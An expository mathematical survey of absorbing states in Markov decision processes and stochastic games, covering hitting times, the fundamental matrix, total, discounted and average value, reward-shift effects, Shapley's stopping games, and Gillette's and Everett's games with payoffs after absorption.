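# Absorbing states in Markov decision processes and stochastic games: hitting times, termination and the definition of value

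## Absorbing states, hitting times and ways to add up rewards

An absorbing state is a state that a random process cannot leave once it enters. Examples are bankruptcy in a gambling game and the breakdown of a machine that nobody can repair. The idea comes from the theory of Markov chains, and it matters most in two models of decision making that build on them: Markov decision processes, in which one person acts over time under uncertainty, and stochastic games, in which several people do. In both models, people try to collect as much reward as they can, and entering an absorbing state usually means that there is none left to collect. Both chance and their own actions affect when this happens. Comparing two ways of acting therefore often means comparing reward streams of different lengths, which requires a rule for what the time after the end is worth.

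### Chains, decision processes and games

A Markov chain moves among a set of states in steps, with no decisions involved. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state. For a chain with n states, these probabilities form an n × n transition matrix P, whose entry P_ij is the probability of going from state i to state j in one step.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a decision maker to a Markov chain. In state s she picks an action a, collects a reward r(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). Her rule for picking actions is called a policy. A policy may choose actions at random and may use the whole history, but a stationary policy uses only the current state. Under a stationary policy, the states form a Markov chain.

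In a stochastic game, two or more players act at once, and their joint choice determines both the payoffs and the transition probabilities. (Game theorists say "strategy" where the MDP literature says "policy".) Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, treats an MDP as a stochastic game with one player, and a Markov chain as a game in which each player has a single action in every state. Also, if all players but one commit to stationary strategies, the remaining player faces an ordinary MDP. Results about Markov chains are therefore often useful for studying MDPs and stochastic games.

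### Where a process ends, and when

In a Markov chain, state i is absorbing if P_ii = 1. In an MDP this must hold for every action, and in a game for every combination of actions. An absorbing set is a set of states that the process never leaves once it enters, whatever actions are chosen, though it may still move between states within the set.

In its bare sense, "absorbing" means only that the process cannot leave the state, but many authors add further conditions. The textbook chapter *Decision Processes*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines an absorbing or "stopping" state as one where all actions lead straight back with zero reward, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has the same definition. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, require zero reward inside the absorbing set and also a finite expected time to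 reach it under every policy. Each of these conditions can fail without the others. A player can get stuck in a state that gives a reward of 5 per step for ever, and a policy may avoid an absorbing state altogether. An absorbing state with zero reward that stands for the end of the process is usually called a cemetery state. Adding one is a bookkeeping device that turns a process that stops into one that runs for ever and has zero reward after a certain point.

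Making a set absorbing is a modelling choice that can change the problem. Suppose the aim is to reach a target while seldom entering a forbidden set. In a formulation by Ávila and Junca, a path can enter the forbidden set, leave it, and still reach the target. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) turns the forbidden set into an absorbing "cemetery set", so such a path does not count as a success.

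Write X_t for the state at time t, and let A be a set of states. The hitting time of A is

T = inf{t ≥ 0 : X_t is in A}, with inf of the empty set = ∞.

This is just the first time the process is in A, with the value ∞ for a path that never gets there. A process that starts in A has T = 0. (Some texts count from t = 1 instead. In Lancaster University's *Markov chains*, the hitting time of a state from itself is then the time of the first return.)

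T is a random variable, a function that assigns a number or ∞ to each infinite sequence of states. The policy does not appear in its formula, but it affects the distribution of T, because a starting state and a policy together fix a probability distribution over paths. A gambler with 10 coins who stakes them all on the first fair toss has T = 1 with probability one half. If he stakes one coin at a time, he cannot go broke before the tenth toss. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau use a single T and attach the policy to the probability and the expectation, writing P_π and E_π. De Jongh, Boucherie and van Lieshout (2025), in *Controlling the low-temperature Ising model using spatiotemporal Markov decision theory*, use an equivalent notation that attaches the policy and the starting state to the hitting time.

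T is also a stopping time, meaning that the states up to any time t determine whether T has occurred by then. The time of the toss just before the one that ruins the gambler is well defined on every path that ends in ruin, but it is not a stopping time, because recognising it requires knowing the next toss. The stopping-time property matters for defining value because it means an instruction such as "pay until T, then stop" can be carried out without foresight. We can also cut a path at T and treat the rest as a fresh start from the state X_T.

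In a chain with finitely many states, the expected hitting time from a state is finite exactly when the probability of ever hitting the set is 1. *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (2026) starts from this classical relation. If the hitting time T is infinite with positive probability, its mean is infinite. For the other direction, *Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (2026) uses a standard argument for a target state that the chain reaches with probability 1 from every state. For some number of steps M and some probability q > 0, the process reaches the target within M steps with probability at least q from any state. The probability of missing it for k blocks of M steps in a row is therefore at most (1 − q)^k. The expected hitting time is the sum of P(T > t) over t = 0, 1, 2, …, so it is at most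 M(1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …) = M/q. With infinitely many states the relation can fail. For example, a fair random walk on the whole numbers that starts at 1 reaches 0 with probability 1, but the expected time to do so is infinite.

### Counting visits before the end

LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* gives, with proofs, an exact calculation of how long absorption takes and where it happens in a finite chain. If an absorbing state can be reached from every state, all non-absorbing states are transient. The calculation then needs only two blocks of the transition matrix P: Q, which contains the probabilities of moves among transient states, and R, which contains the probabilities of moves from transient to absorbing states.

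The matrix power Q^n contains the probabilities of being in each transient state after n steps, and these go to zero by the block argument above. Adding them up over all n gives the expected number of visits:

N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)^−1.

The inverse exists because any vector x with x = Qx also satisfies x = Q^n x for every n, and Q^n x goes to zero, so x must be zero. N is the fundamental matrix of the chain. Its entry N_ij is the expected number of visits to transient state j from a start in i, counting the start itself when i = j. Two more quantities follow from it:

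- The expected time until absorption is the sum of row i of N, so the vector of expected times is N·1, where 1 is a column of ones.
- The probability of ending up in a particular absorbing state is an entry of NR. To end there, the process must visit some transient state k and jump from k to the absorbing state, and NR adds up expected visits times jump probabilities.

In LibreTexts' example, a man walks along a street with corners 0 to 4. His home is at corner 0 and a bar is at corner 4, and he stays at whichever he reaches first. From corners 1, 2 and 3 he goes left or right with probability ½ each. The rows of Q are (0, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, 0). Inverting I − Q gives the expected visits in this table, and the other columns are calculated from them.

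| Start | Visits to corner 1 | Visits to corner 2 | Visits to corner 3 | Expected steps | Ends at home | Ends at the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

We can check this by looking one step ahead. From corner 2, the man moves to corner 1 or 3 with equal probability. The expected time from each of those corners is 3, so his expected time from corner 2 is 1 + ½·3 + ½·3 = 4.

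The one-step equations need more care when the process can get stuck outside the target. Suppose the target is the bar alone, and h is the probability of ever reaching it. At home the equation is h(0) = h(0), which any number satisfies. Setting h = 1 at every corner therefore solves the whole system, but the correct answer is the smallest nonnegative solution, which has h(0) = 0. The expected time to reach the bar from home satisfies t(0) = 1 + t(0), whose only solution is ∞. Since the man may go home from any of the three middle corners, his expected time to the bar is infinite from each of them too.

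The same matrix also gives expected total rewards. If h_i now stands for the expected reward of one step from transient state i, the expected reward collected until absorption is the vector N·h. A reward of 1 for every step gives the expected time to absorption, and a reward of 1 for walking through the front door gives the probability of ending at home. *Markov Rewards Processes with Impulse Rewards and Absorbing States* (Tan, Mahdaviani and Khisti, 2021) derives the result for rewards attached to moves between states, without adding an extra state for every possible move. In an MDP, every stationary policy has its own Q and hence its own N. Counting expected visits to state-action pairs instead of states gives the occupation measure, whose total mass is E_π[T].

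### Total, discounted and average value

A machine pays 1 per step and, after each payment, fails permanently with probability p = 0.01. "Failed" is a cemetery state. If the machine works at time 0, then T = k with probability (1 − p)^(k−1)·p for k = 1, 2, 3, …, and the machine makes exactly T payments. How much is it worth?

The total value is the expected plain sum of rewards. The machine has one transient state, so Q = 0.99, N = 1/(1 − 0.99), and the total value is 1/p = 100. Half of such machines fail within 69 steps, but the long-lived ones raise the mean. Total value is the most natural measure when the process is certain to end, and of little use otherwise. As *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* points out, an endless stream of $1 payments and an endless stream of $100 payments have the same total. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning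 For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives the precise condition for finite MDPs. All total values are finite if, within some fixed number of steps, every policy reaches the terminal state from every state with at least some fixed positive probability. Without that guarantee, a reward of 1 on every step gives some policy an infinite total.

The discounted value multiplies the reward at time t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Looking one step ahead, the machine's discounted value V satisfies V = 1 + γ(1 − p)V, so

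V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)),

which is about 50.25 for γ = 0.99. The general formula for a stationary policy replaces N by (I − γQ)^−1. Only the product γ(1 − p) matters here, so discounting has the same effect as an extra 1% chance of failure per step, which is how Lloyd Shapley's games of 1953 allow one to read it. Game theorists usually multiply the sum by λ = 1 − γ, so that a constant stream of 1 is worth 1. On that scale the machine is worth about 0.50.

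The average value is the long-run mean reward per step. For the machine it is 0, because a finite total reward averaged over infinitely many steps is 0. The average criterion, which is designed for processes that continue indefinitely, therefore gives the same value to a machine that lasts 100 steps and one that lasts a million.

Even there its definition takes some care, because the running average need not converge. Neyman gives an example with two states and a strategy that switches between rewards of 1 and 0 in blocks of rapidly growing length. A coin toss at the start decides which blocks have reward 1. The expected reward is ½ at every step from the second on, but on each path the running average repeatedly falls back towards 0. The lower limit of the expected averages is therefore ½, while the expectation of the lower limits is 0. For an MDP with finitely many states and actions, Neyman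 shows that one stationary policy is optimal under both definitions, so a policy can be chosen without deciding between them.

Here is the failing machine next to two others that also give a reward of 1 per step. One lasts exactly 100 steps and the other never fails.

| Machine | Total value | Discounted value, γ = 0.99 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails with probability 0.01 per step | 100 | 50.25 | 0 |
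| Lasts exactly 100 steps | 100 | 63.40 | 0 |
| Never fails | ∞ | 100 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same expected lifetime and different discounted values. To see why, add up a reward of 1 per step on a path that ends at T. The sum 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1) equals (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), so its expected value is

(1 − E[γ^T])/(1 − γ).

Under discounting, the value depends on E[γ^T], with γ^∞ = 0. For the failing machine, E[γ^T] = γp/(1 − γ(1 − p)) ≈ 0.497. For the machine that lasts exactly 100 steps, it is 0.99^100 ≈ 0.366. A random lifetime always has a larger E[γ^T] than a fixed lifetime with the same mean, because discounting gives more weight to the steps lost to early failures than to those gained from late ones. Using the mean lifetime in the fixed-length formula would overvalue the failing machine by about 13.

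A single reward of 1 on reaching a target at time T has expected discounted value E[γ^T]. De Jongh and colleagues use this for a controller that flips spins in a model of a magnet to drive it towards a target configuration. With a reward of 1 for every step in the target, they write a policy's discounted value in terms of E[γ^T] and the corresponding expectation for the return time. When the target is absorbing, their formula reduces to E[γ^T]/(1 − γ) from any other starting state. Under discounting, minimising the expected arrival time and maximising the value can therefore require different policies.

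### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose someone adds a constant c to every reward before the end and leaves the cemetery state at 0. On a path that ends at T the extra income is c(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)). In expectation, the value of policy π changes by

c(1 − E_π[γ^T])/(1 − γ).

For γ = 1 the change is c·E_π[T]. The policy affects the change only through T, but that is enough to upset rankings.

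Give the owner of the failing machine a second option: "off", which sends the machine to the cemetery state before any payment, so that T = 0 and the value is 0. Running it is worth 50.25, so she runs it. Now let every payment be −1 instead of +1, which is a shift of c = −2. The value of running changes by −2 × 50.25 and becomes −50.25. Off is still worth 0, and the owner switches the machine off. (The reversal does not hang on the timing. If switching off took one step and that step also got the shift, off would be worth −2, which still beats −50.25.)

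In a process that never ends, T = ∞ under every policy, so adding c to every reward changes the value of every policy by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). For example, if the machine never fails and has an idle mode with a reward of 0 per step forever, running is worth 100 and idling 0. Subtracting 2 from every reward changes these values to −100 and −200, and running is still better. The sign of the rewards therefore doesn't help determine which policy is best in an endless process, but it may determine this in a process that can end. Whenever two policies have different values of E[γ^T], some constant c will reverse their order.

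In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) report this as a limit of their method, which speeds up learning in endless tasks by subtracting the average reward from every reward. Their counterexample is a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 until the walker reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. Adding 1 to every reward makes them all 0, and then all policies are equally good, including those that never reach the goal.

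Learning programs also run into this problem in practice. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, built a pair of test tasks with three states, in which a program can shuttle between two states until time runs out or move to a terminal state and finish early. All rewards are +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so it is best to keep shuttling in the first and finish early in the second. They tested three implementations of one algorithm that learns by imitating an expert. Two matched the expert in the +1 task and did worse than random behaviour in the −1 task; the third succeeded in the −1 task and failed in the +1 task. Each implementation passed one task, so testing it on that task alone would have revealed no fault. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two errors "survival bias" and "termination bias", and traces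 both to the implicit value of 0 for the terminal state. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a case in which a program learns rewards from people's preferences and the rewards fit the data equally well whatever constant is added to them, although that constant can determine whether ending the task is desirable.

One safe way to change rewards is to choose a function Φ on the states, called the potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Along a path that ends at time T, the intermediate terms cancel, so the discounted sum of these additions is γ^T·Φ(X_T) − Φ(X_0). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the condition for tasks that end, where it is enough for Φ to be 0 at every absorbing terminal state. The sum is then −Φ(X_0), which no policy can influence.

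Adding a constant c is a change of this form, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. Because this potential is not 0 in the cemetery state, it leaves a term, −c·γ^T/(1 − γ), that depends on the policy. A closing payment of c/(1 − γ) at time T, equal to the value of receiving c per step from then on, cancels this term. For the machine with c = −2, the owner pays 200 when it stops. Running is then worth −149.75 and switching off −200, so she runs the machine, as she did when it paid +1.

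## Games that stop with positive probability (1953)

The owner of the failing machine acts alone, but Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician at Princeton, studied such processes when two players with opposed interests control them. In *Stochastic Games*, Shapley (1953) assumed that every step has some chance of ending the game, whatever the players do, and proved that each starting state then has a definite value. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe his model as the first general dynamic model of a game.

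### The model and a bound on the total

The game has finitely many states. In state k, players I and II simultaneously choose actions i and j, each from a finite list. Player II pays player I the amount r(k, i, j), which may be negative. The game then stops with probability s(k, i, j), and otherwise moves to state l with probability p(l | k, i, j). Player I tries to maximize the expected sum of payments and player II tries to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum.

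Let s be the smallest of the stopping probabilities and M the largest payment in absolute value. Shapley's assumption is that s > 0. The game is then still running after n steps with probability at most (1 − s)^n, so the expected total is at most

M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s

in absolute value. With payments of at most 5 and a stopping probability of at least 1%, for example, no pair of strategies can produce an expected total above 500. The players may influence when the game ends, but they cannot make it last for ever except with probability 0.

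### The Shapley equation

In a matrix game, each player chooses once, at the same time. Player I picks a row, player II picks a column, and the matrix entry there is the payment to player I. Both may randomise. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, every matrix A has a value, val A. Whatever the other does, player I can randomise so that the expected payment is at least val A, and player II can randomise so that it is at most val A.

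Now suppose the players already know what each state is worth, and write v(l) for the worth of state l. In state k they face a matrix game whose entries are the payment now plus the expected worth of what follows. The worth of state k must be the value of that matrix game:

v(k) = val [ r(k, i, j) + Σ_l p(l | k, i, j)·v(l) ].

This is the Shapley equation. The sum has no term for stopping because the game is worth 0 once it has stopped. If player II has only one action in every state, the equation becomes the Bellman equation for player I.

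The equation defines v in terms of itself, so it is not obvious that it has exactly one solution. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, goes through Shapley's argument that it does. Let T be the operation that takes any list of numbers v, one for each state, and returns the right-hand side of the equation. A solution is a list that T leaves unchanged.

The proof uses a simple fact about matrix games: if no entry changes by more than d, the value changes by no more than d. Player I can keep her old strategy, which loses her at most d, and the same goes for player II. Take two lists u and v that differ by at most D in any state. The payments are the same in both matrices, so the entries differ only by Σ_l p(l | k, i, j)(u(l) − v(l)). The probabilities in this sum add up to 1 − s(k, i, j), which is at most 1 − s. The entries therefore differ by at most (1 − s)D, and so do the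 values. In symbols,

max |Tu − Tv| ≤ (1 − s)·max |u − v|.

T is a contraction with modulus 1 − s. Applying it to two different solutions would bring them closer together, but T leaves solutions unchanged, so there is at most one. Applying T repeatedly to any starting list gives a sequence that converges to the solution. If the starting list is all zeros, the n-th list contains the values of the game cut off after n steps, and its error is at most (1 − s)^n·M/s.

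We still have to show that the players can guarantee the solution v. Suppose that whenever the game is in state k, player I uses an optimal strategy for the matrix game in the Shapley equation. Whatever player II does, the expected payment now plus the expected worth of the next state is at least v(k). Applying this repeatedly shows that, for a game starting in state k, the expected payments over n steps plus the expected worth of the state then reached are at least v(k). The game lasts that long with probability at most (1 − s)^n, so the expected worth of the state reached shrinks to 0 as n grows, and the expected total payment is at least v(k). By the same argument, player II can hold it to at most v(k). Both players thus have optimal stationary strategies, and an opponent gains nothing by remembering the history of the game.

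Sorin's *Discounted Stochastic Games* shows that in a discounted game, a player whose strategy is within ε of optimal in each state's matrix game loses at most ε/λ overall. If the game instead stops with probability at least s at each step, the bound is ε/s, because the game lasts at most 1/s steps on average.

### Two states and a coin

A small example comes from Raghavan, in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, who states it with a discount factor of 0.5. In its stopping form, each player picks "first" or "second". If both pick "first", player II pays 3, and if both pick "second", she pays 1. After either match they play the same game again, provided that a fair coin allows it; on tails the game is over. If their choices differ, she pays nothing and the game moves to a second state where all payments are 0. That state is worth 0, so only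 the value v of the starting state is unknown. It satisfies

v = val [ 3 + v/2, 0 ; 0, 1 + v/2 ],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. A matrix with positive entries a and b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the value ab/(a + b), and both players pick "first" with probability b/(a + b). Starting from v = 0, the iteration goes as follows.

| Iteration | Diagonal entries | Probability of "first" | New v |
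|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 1 | 0.250 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3.375 and 1.375 | 0.289 | 297/304 ≈ 0.9770 |
| 3 | 3.488 and 1.488 | 0.299 | 1.0433 |
| Limit | 3.535 and 1.535 | 0.303 | 1.0704 |

Here s = ½, so the error must at least halve each time, and it actually falls by about 70%. The general bound M/s is 3/0.5 = 6, far above the true value.

The limit, (−4 + 2√13)/3, is irrational even though every payment and probability in the game is rational, so no procedure that only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides those numbers can reach it in finitely many steps. By contrast, in a finite MDP with rational data, every deterministic stationary policy has a rational discounted value because that value solves a system of linear equations.

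### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Raghavan remarks that later authors mostly studied discounted games instead of Shapley's stopping games, and that the two are equivalent. Each kind of game can be converted into the other.

A discounted game that never ends becomes a stopping game if we multiply every transition probability by the discount factor γ and send the remaining 1 − γ to a cemetery state. The chance of still playing at time t is then γ^t, independently of everything else. A payment at time t therefore contributes γ^t times its size to the expected total, as it does to the discounted sum. Hansen, Koucký and colleagues (2012) use this construction in *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games* to compute the values of games without discounting. They stop the game with probability λ, multiply transitions by 1 − λ, and let λ become very small.

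Conversely, dividing a stopping game's transition probabilities by 1 − s turns the game into a discounted game with γ = 1 − s. If every stopping probability equals s, the new probabilities add up to 1, and the result is an ordinary discounted game. If some actions carry a greater risk of stopping, their new probabilities add up to less than 1, and the shortfall, (s(k, i, j) − s)/(1 − s), becomes the probability of moving to a cemetery state. So every Shapley game is a discounted game with one fixed discount factor, possibly with an added cemetery state.

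The normalised form, with its factor λ = 1 − γ, gives a second way to read discounting as stopping. Counting stages from 1, the payment at stage m has weight λ(1 − λ)^(m−1). This is also the probability that the game stops right after stage m if it stops with probability λ after each stage. The normalised value is therefore the expected size of a single payment made at the last stage. *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (2010) presents this single-payment version and lets the stopping probability depend on the state.

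### The effective discount factor

The value of the failing machine depended on impatience and real stopping only through the product γ(1 − p), the effective discount factor, which was 0.9801 for that machine. Economists often derive γ from an interest rate r as 1/(1 + r), as Renault (2019) notes in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*. With an interest rate of 5% and a 2% chance of stopping each year, the effective discount factor is 0.98/1.05, or about 0.933.

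When the hazard depends on the state k and the action a, the effective factor becomes γ(1 − p(k, a)). Suppose the owner can run her machine gently, earning 1 per step with a failure probability of 1%, or hard, earning 1.5 per step with a failure probability of 3%. With γ = 0.99, running it gently is worth 50.25, as before, and running it hard is worth 1.5/(1 − 0.99·0.97) ≈ 37.8. An analyst who applied the factor 0.9801 to both would value hard running at about 75.4 and wrongly recommend it. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) states more generally that a constant γ may misrepresent random termination when termination depends on states or actions.

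The hard machine can still be worth more if the owner is impatient enough. With γ = 0.9, the gentle machine is worth about 9.2 and the hard one 11.8, because she now cares little about the steps she loses.

The probability of stopping sometimes depends on the past. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), an outside observer stops the agent with a probability that depends on the costs it has accumulated. If the accumulated cost is made part of the state, the survival probability becomes a discount factor that depends on the enlarged state and falls as costs accumulate.

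The hazard may also be constant but unknown. Suppose the survival probability per step is fixed at either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal chances. The chance of surviving the first step is 0.7. The chance of then surviving the second is (0.25 + 0.81)/(0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.76, because survival is evidence of the safer process. No single γ fits both numbers. Shwartz, in *Death and Discounting*, shows that a sum of discounted costs with different discount factors generally describes partial information of this kind, not a process with several time scales. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives hyperbolic discounting in the same way in continuous time. If the unknown constant hazard has a gamma distribution with shape α and rate β, the probability of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + t/β)^α, which falls by a smaller fraction per unit of time as t grows.

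### What the equivalence loses

Discounting and random stopping give the same expected total, but the totals have different distributions. A reward of 1 per step with γ = 0.9 has a discounted sum of exactly 10. If the process instead stops with probability 0.1 after each payment, the total has mean 10, variance 0.9/0.1² = 90 and standard deviation about 9.5. In this case, 10% of runs end after a single payment, and about 35% make more than ten payments.

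A risk-averse person will value these differently. With the utility function 1 − e^(−0.1x), for example, the random total is worth as much as a certain payment of about 7.2. The best policy can differ too. Under discounting, later rewards are smaller, so a person with this kind of utility becomes less cautious over time, and her best policy may change. For processes that actually terminate, *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) proves that a stationary policy is optimal for the total reward under a risk measure based on the same exponential utility.

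Players can also differ in how much they discount future payments, but the game ends for both at once. Suppose player I values a payment one step later at 0.9 of its size and player II at 0.5. If player I pays 1 now and gets 1.5 back at the next step, she gains 0.9·1.5 − 1 = 0.35, and player II gains 1 − 0.5·1.5 = 0.25. The game is no longer zero-sum, so Shapley's theorem does not cover it. A shared chance of stopping does not let both players gain in this way unless they disagree about its size.

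In games that are not zero-sum, the usual aim is to find an equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Rogers (1969), in *Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Games*, proves that a stationary equilibrium exists when the players share a discount factor, and Sorin gives a similar proof. Both use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem instead of a contraction, so they show that an equilibrium exists but not that it is unique.

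Discounting also affects how strategies rank when only success matters. Suppose one strategy reaches a goal at step 2 with probability 0.8, and another reaches it at step 20 with probability 0.9. With a reward of 1 for success and γ = 0.99, the quick strategy scores 0.784 and the slow one 0.736, although the slow one succeeds more often. In the stopping version this ranking is correct, because the game may end during the extra 18 steps. Without that risk, the slow strategy should rank higher. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore suggests γ = 1 when the aim is to maximise the probability of success in episodes that can end early. The total reward stays finite because each episode has a maximum length.

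### Survival in repeated games

A repeated game is a stochastic game with one state, because the players play the same one-step game in every period. In *Stochastic Discounting in Repeated Games*, Barlo and Ürgün (2011) say that the accepted interpretation of the discount factor in repeated games is the probability that a player survives into the next period. They trace this interpretation to Rubinstein (1982) and to Osborne and Rubinstein's 1994 textbook.

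This reading explains how selfish players can cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, let mutual cooperation give each player 2 and mutual defection 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, and both defect from then on. Cooperating is worth 2/(1 − γ), while defecting now is worth 3 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if γ is at least ½, that is, if the players are at least as likely as not to meet again. The strategies never refer to a last round, and the players don't know which round it will be. If they did, they would defect in it, and then also in the one before, and so on back to the start.

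Experimenters use the same idea because participants can't play forever. In *Strategic complexity and cognitive skills affect brain response in interactive decision-making*, people played sequences of two games, a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game, against computerised opponents until a random event ended the sequence.

A constant discount factor implies that the probability of the game continuing doesn't depend on anything that has happened in it. In Barlo and Ürgün's model, accumulated random shocks determine this probability, and the players see its current value before they act. Barlo and Ürgün prove a folk theorem, which says that patient players can still support almost any outcome that gives each of them more than she could secure alone. But they also prove that on every equilibrium path, and for any number K, the players eventually repeat an equilibrium of the one-step game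 for K consecutive periods, with probability 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means K mutual defections in a row. This happens because the continuation probability eventually falls so low that even a run of K good shocks cannot raise it enough to make the threat of future punishment effective.

Barlo and Ürgün report a result by Baye and Jansen (1996) for discount factors that vary independently of the past. If the players choose their actions before they learn the current factor, the folk theorem holds. If they learn it first, they cannot attain average payoffs on the efficient frontier in equilibrium, because defecting is tempting when the factor is low.

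### Dropping the assumption that play ends

Hoffman and Karp (1966), in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, studied games that never stop, with the average payment per step as the payoff. In these games s = 0, so the contraction argument fails. For example, if a machine pays 1 per step and never breaks, T turns v into v + 1, so T leaves no number unchanged.

One solution is to separate the steady income from the advantage of starting in a good state. Write g for the average payment per step and h(k) for the relative advantage of state k. The Shapley equation then becomes

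g + h(k) = val [ r(k, i, j) + Σ_l p(l | k, i, j)·h(l) ].

Adding the same constant to every h(k) changes nothing, so only the differences in h between states matter. For the machine, g = 1. In *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018), Attia and Oliu-Barton credit Hoffman and Karp with a characterisation of this type for the limit of the discounted values as λ goes to 0.

Hoffman and Karp also gave an algorithm, which Raghavan describes in a version for discounted games. It starts with a guess for the values and finds player II's optimal strategies in the resulting matrix games. With these strategies fixed, player I faces an ordinary MDP, whose optimal values become the next guess. In the example with the coin, starting from 0 gives 1.2, 1.091 and 1.074, compared with 0.75, 0.977 and 1.043 for Shapley's iteration. The limit is 1.0704. Each new guess is an upper bound on the value,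 because player II is using a fixed strategy that may not be her best. The algorithm progresses faster than Shapley's iteration, but it has to solve an entire MDP in every round.

The results for the average payoff depend on irreducibility, a strong condition that requires play to be able to get from any state to any other under every pair of stationary strategies. All starting states then have the same average value g. The condition also rules out absorbing states in any game with more than one state, since play cannot leave an absorbing state to reach the others. Rogers recounts that Dean Gillette had already shown in 1957 why some condition is needed. In Gillette's game, play can reach an absorbing state, payments continue after absorption, and stationary strategies cannot achieve the value.

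## Games in which payoffs continue after absorption (from 1957)

Gillette's paper and one by Hugh Everett both appeared in the third volume of *Contributions to the Theory of Games*. Both dropped Shapley's assumption that the game may end at every step. In Gillette's "stochastic games with zero stop probabilities", play goes on forever and the players care about the average payoff per stage. In Everett's "recursive games", all payoffs are 0 until play reaches an absorbing state. Once play reaches an absorbing state in either model, player II pays player I the same amount at every stage from then on, whatever either of them does.

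In Shapley's games, payoffs after absorption were 0, but here they can take any value. Suppose a landlord and a tenant negotiate the rent every month until one of them signs a permanent lease. The lease can be good or bad for the landlord, depending on the rent, and they may never sign one. Adding a constant c to every payoff, before and after absorption, raises the average by c under every pair of strategies, so it cannot reverse a ranking as it did for the failing machine.

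### The payoff of two stationary strategies

An absorbing game has only one state that is not absorbing, so the players face the same choice again and again until the payoff freezes. Elon Kohlberg introduced this class in 1974. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers*, describe such a game by three matrices. When player I picks row i and player II picks column j,

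- g_ij is the payoff at the current stage,
- q_ij is the probability that absorption follows, and
- w_ij is the payoff at every later stage if it does.

Suppose both players use stationary strategies. Write g and q for the expected values of g_ij and q_ij, and qw for the expected value of the product q_ij·w_ij. Let V be the normalised discounted payoff. The first stage contributes λg. The later stages have a total weight of 1 − λ. After absorption they pay the frozen amount, and otherwise the players are back where they began, with V still ahead of them. Hence

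V = λg + (1 − λ)[qw + (1 − q)V],

and solving for V gives

V = (λg + (1 − λ)qw) / (λ + (1 − λ)q).

The failing machine, with g = 1, q = 0.01, w = 0 and λ = 0.01, is worth 0.01/0.0199 ≈ 0.50, as before. If an insurer pays the owner 0.4 at every step after the breakdown, the value rises to about 0.70.

If the strategies are fixed and q is positive, however small, V tends to qw/q, the average frozen payoff, as λ goes to 0, and g no longer matters. If q is 0, V equals g for every λ. A tiny change in behaviour can therefore move the long-run payoff from g to qw/q, which causes most difficulties with patient players. Sorin and Vigeral (2018), in *Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, study what happens when q shrinks along with λ. If q/λ tends to a number c, the stages before absorption have 1/(1 + c) of the total weight in the limit.

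### Everett's recursive games

A recursive game may have several states that are not absorbing, but g is 0 in all of them. Renault gives an example with a single such state:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 1* |
| **Bottom** | 1* | 0* |

A star means that absorption is certain and that player I gets this payoff at the current stage and at all later ones. Only Top against Left lets the game go on. Under discounting, the Shapley equation is

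v = val [ (1 − λ)v, 1 ; 1, 0 ],

and its solution is v = 1/(1 + √λ). Player I plays Bottom with probability √λ/(1 + √λ). For λ = 0.01 the value is 0.909, and it tends to 1 as λ goes to 0.

Without discounting, player I can guarantee any amount below 1, but not 1 itself. To get close to 1, she plays Bottom with a small fixed probability ε at every stage. If player II always plays Left, player I eventually plays Bottom and receives 1. If player II plays Right, the payoff is fixed immediately, and it is 1 with probability 1 − ε. No strategy guarantees exactly 1, because player II has a reply to each one. If player I never plays Bottom, player II always plays Left and the payoff is 0. Otherwise player II plays Left until the first stage at which Bottom has positive probability, then plays Right, which makes the expected payoff less than 1. Everett proved that every recursive game has a value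 and that, for any δ > 0, each player has a stationary strategy that guarantees the value to within δ.

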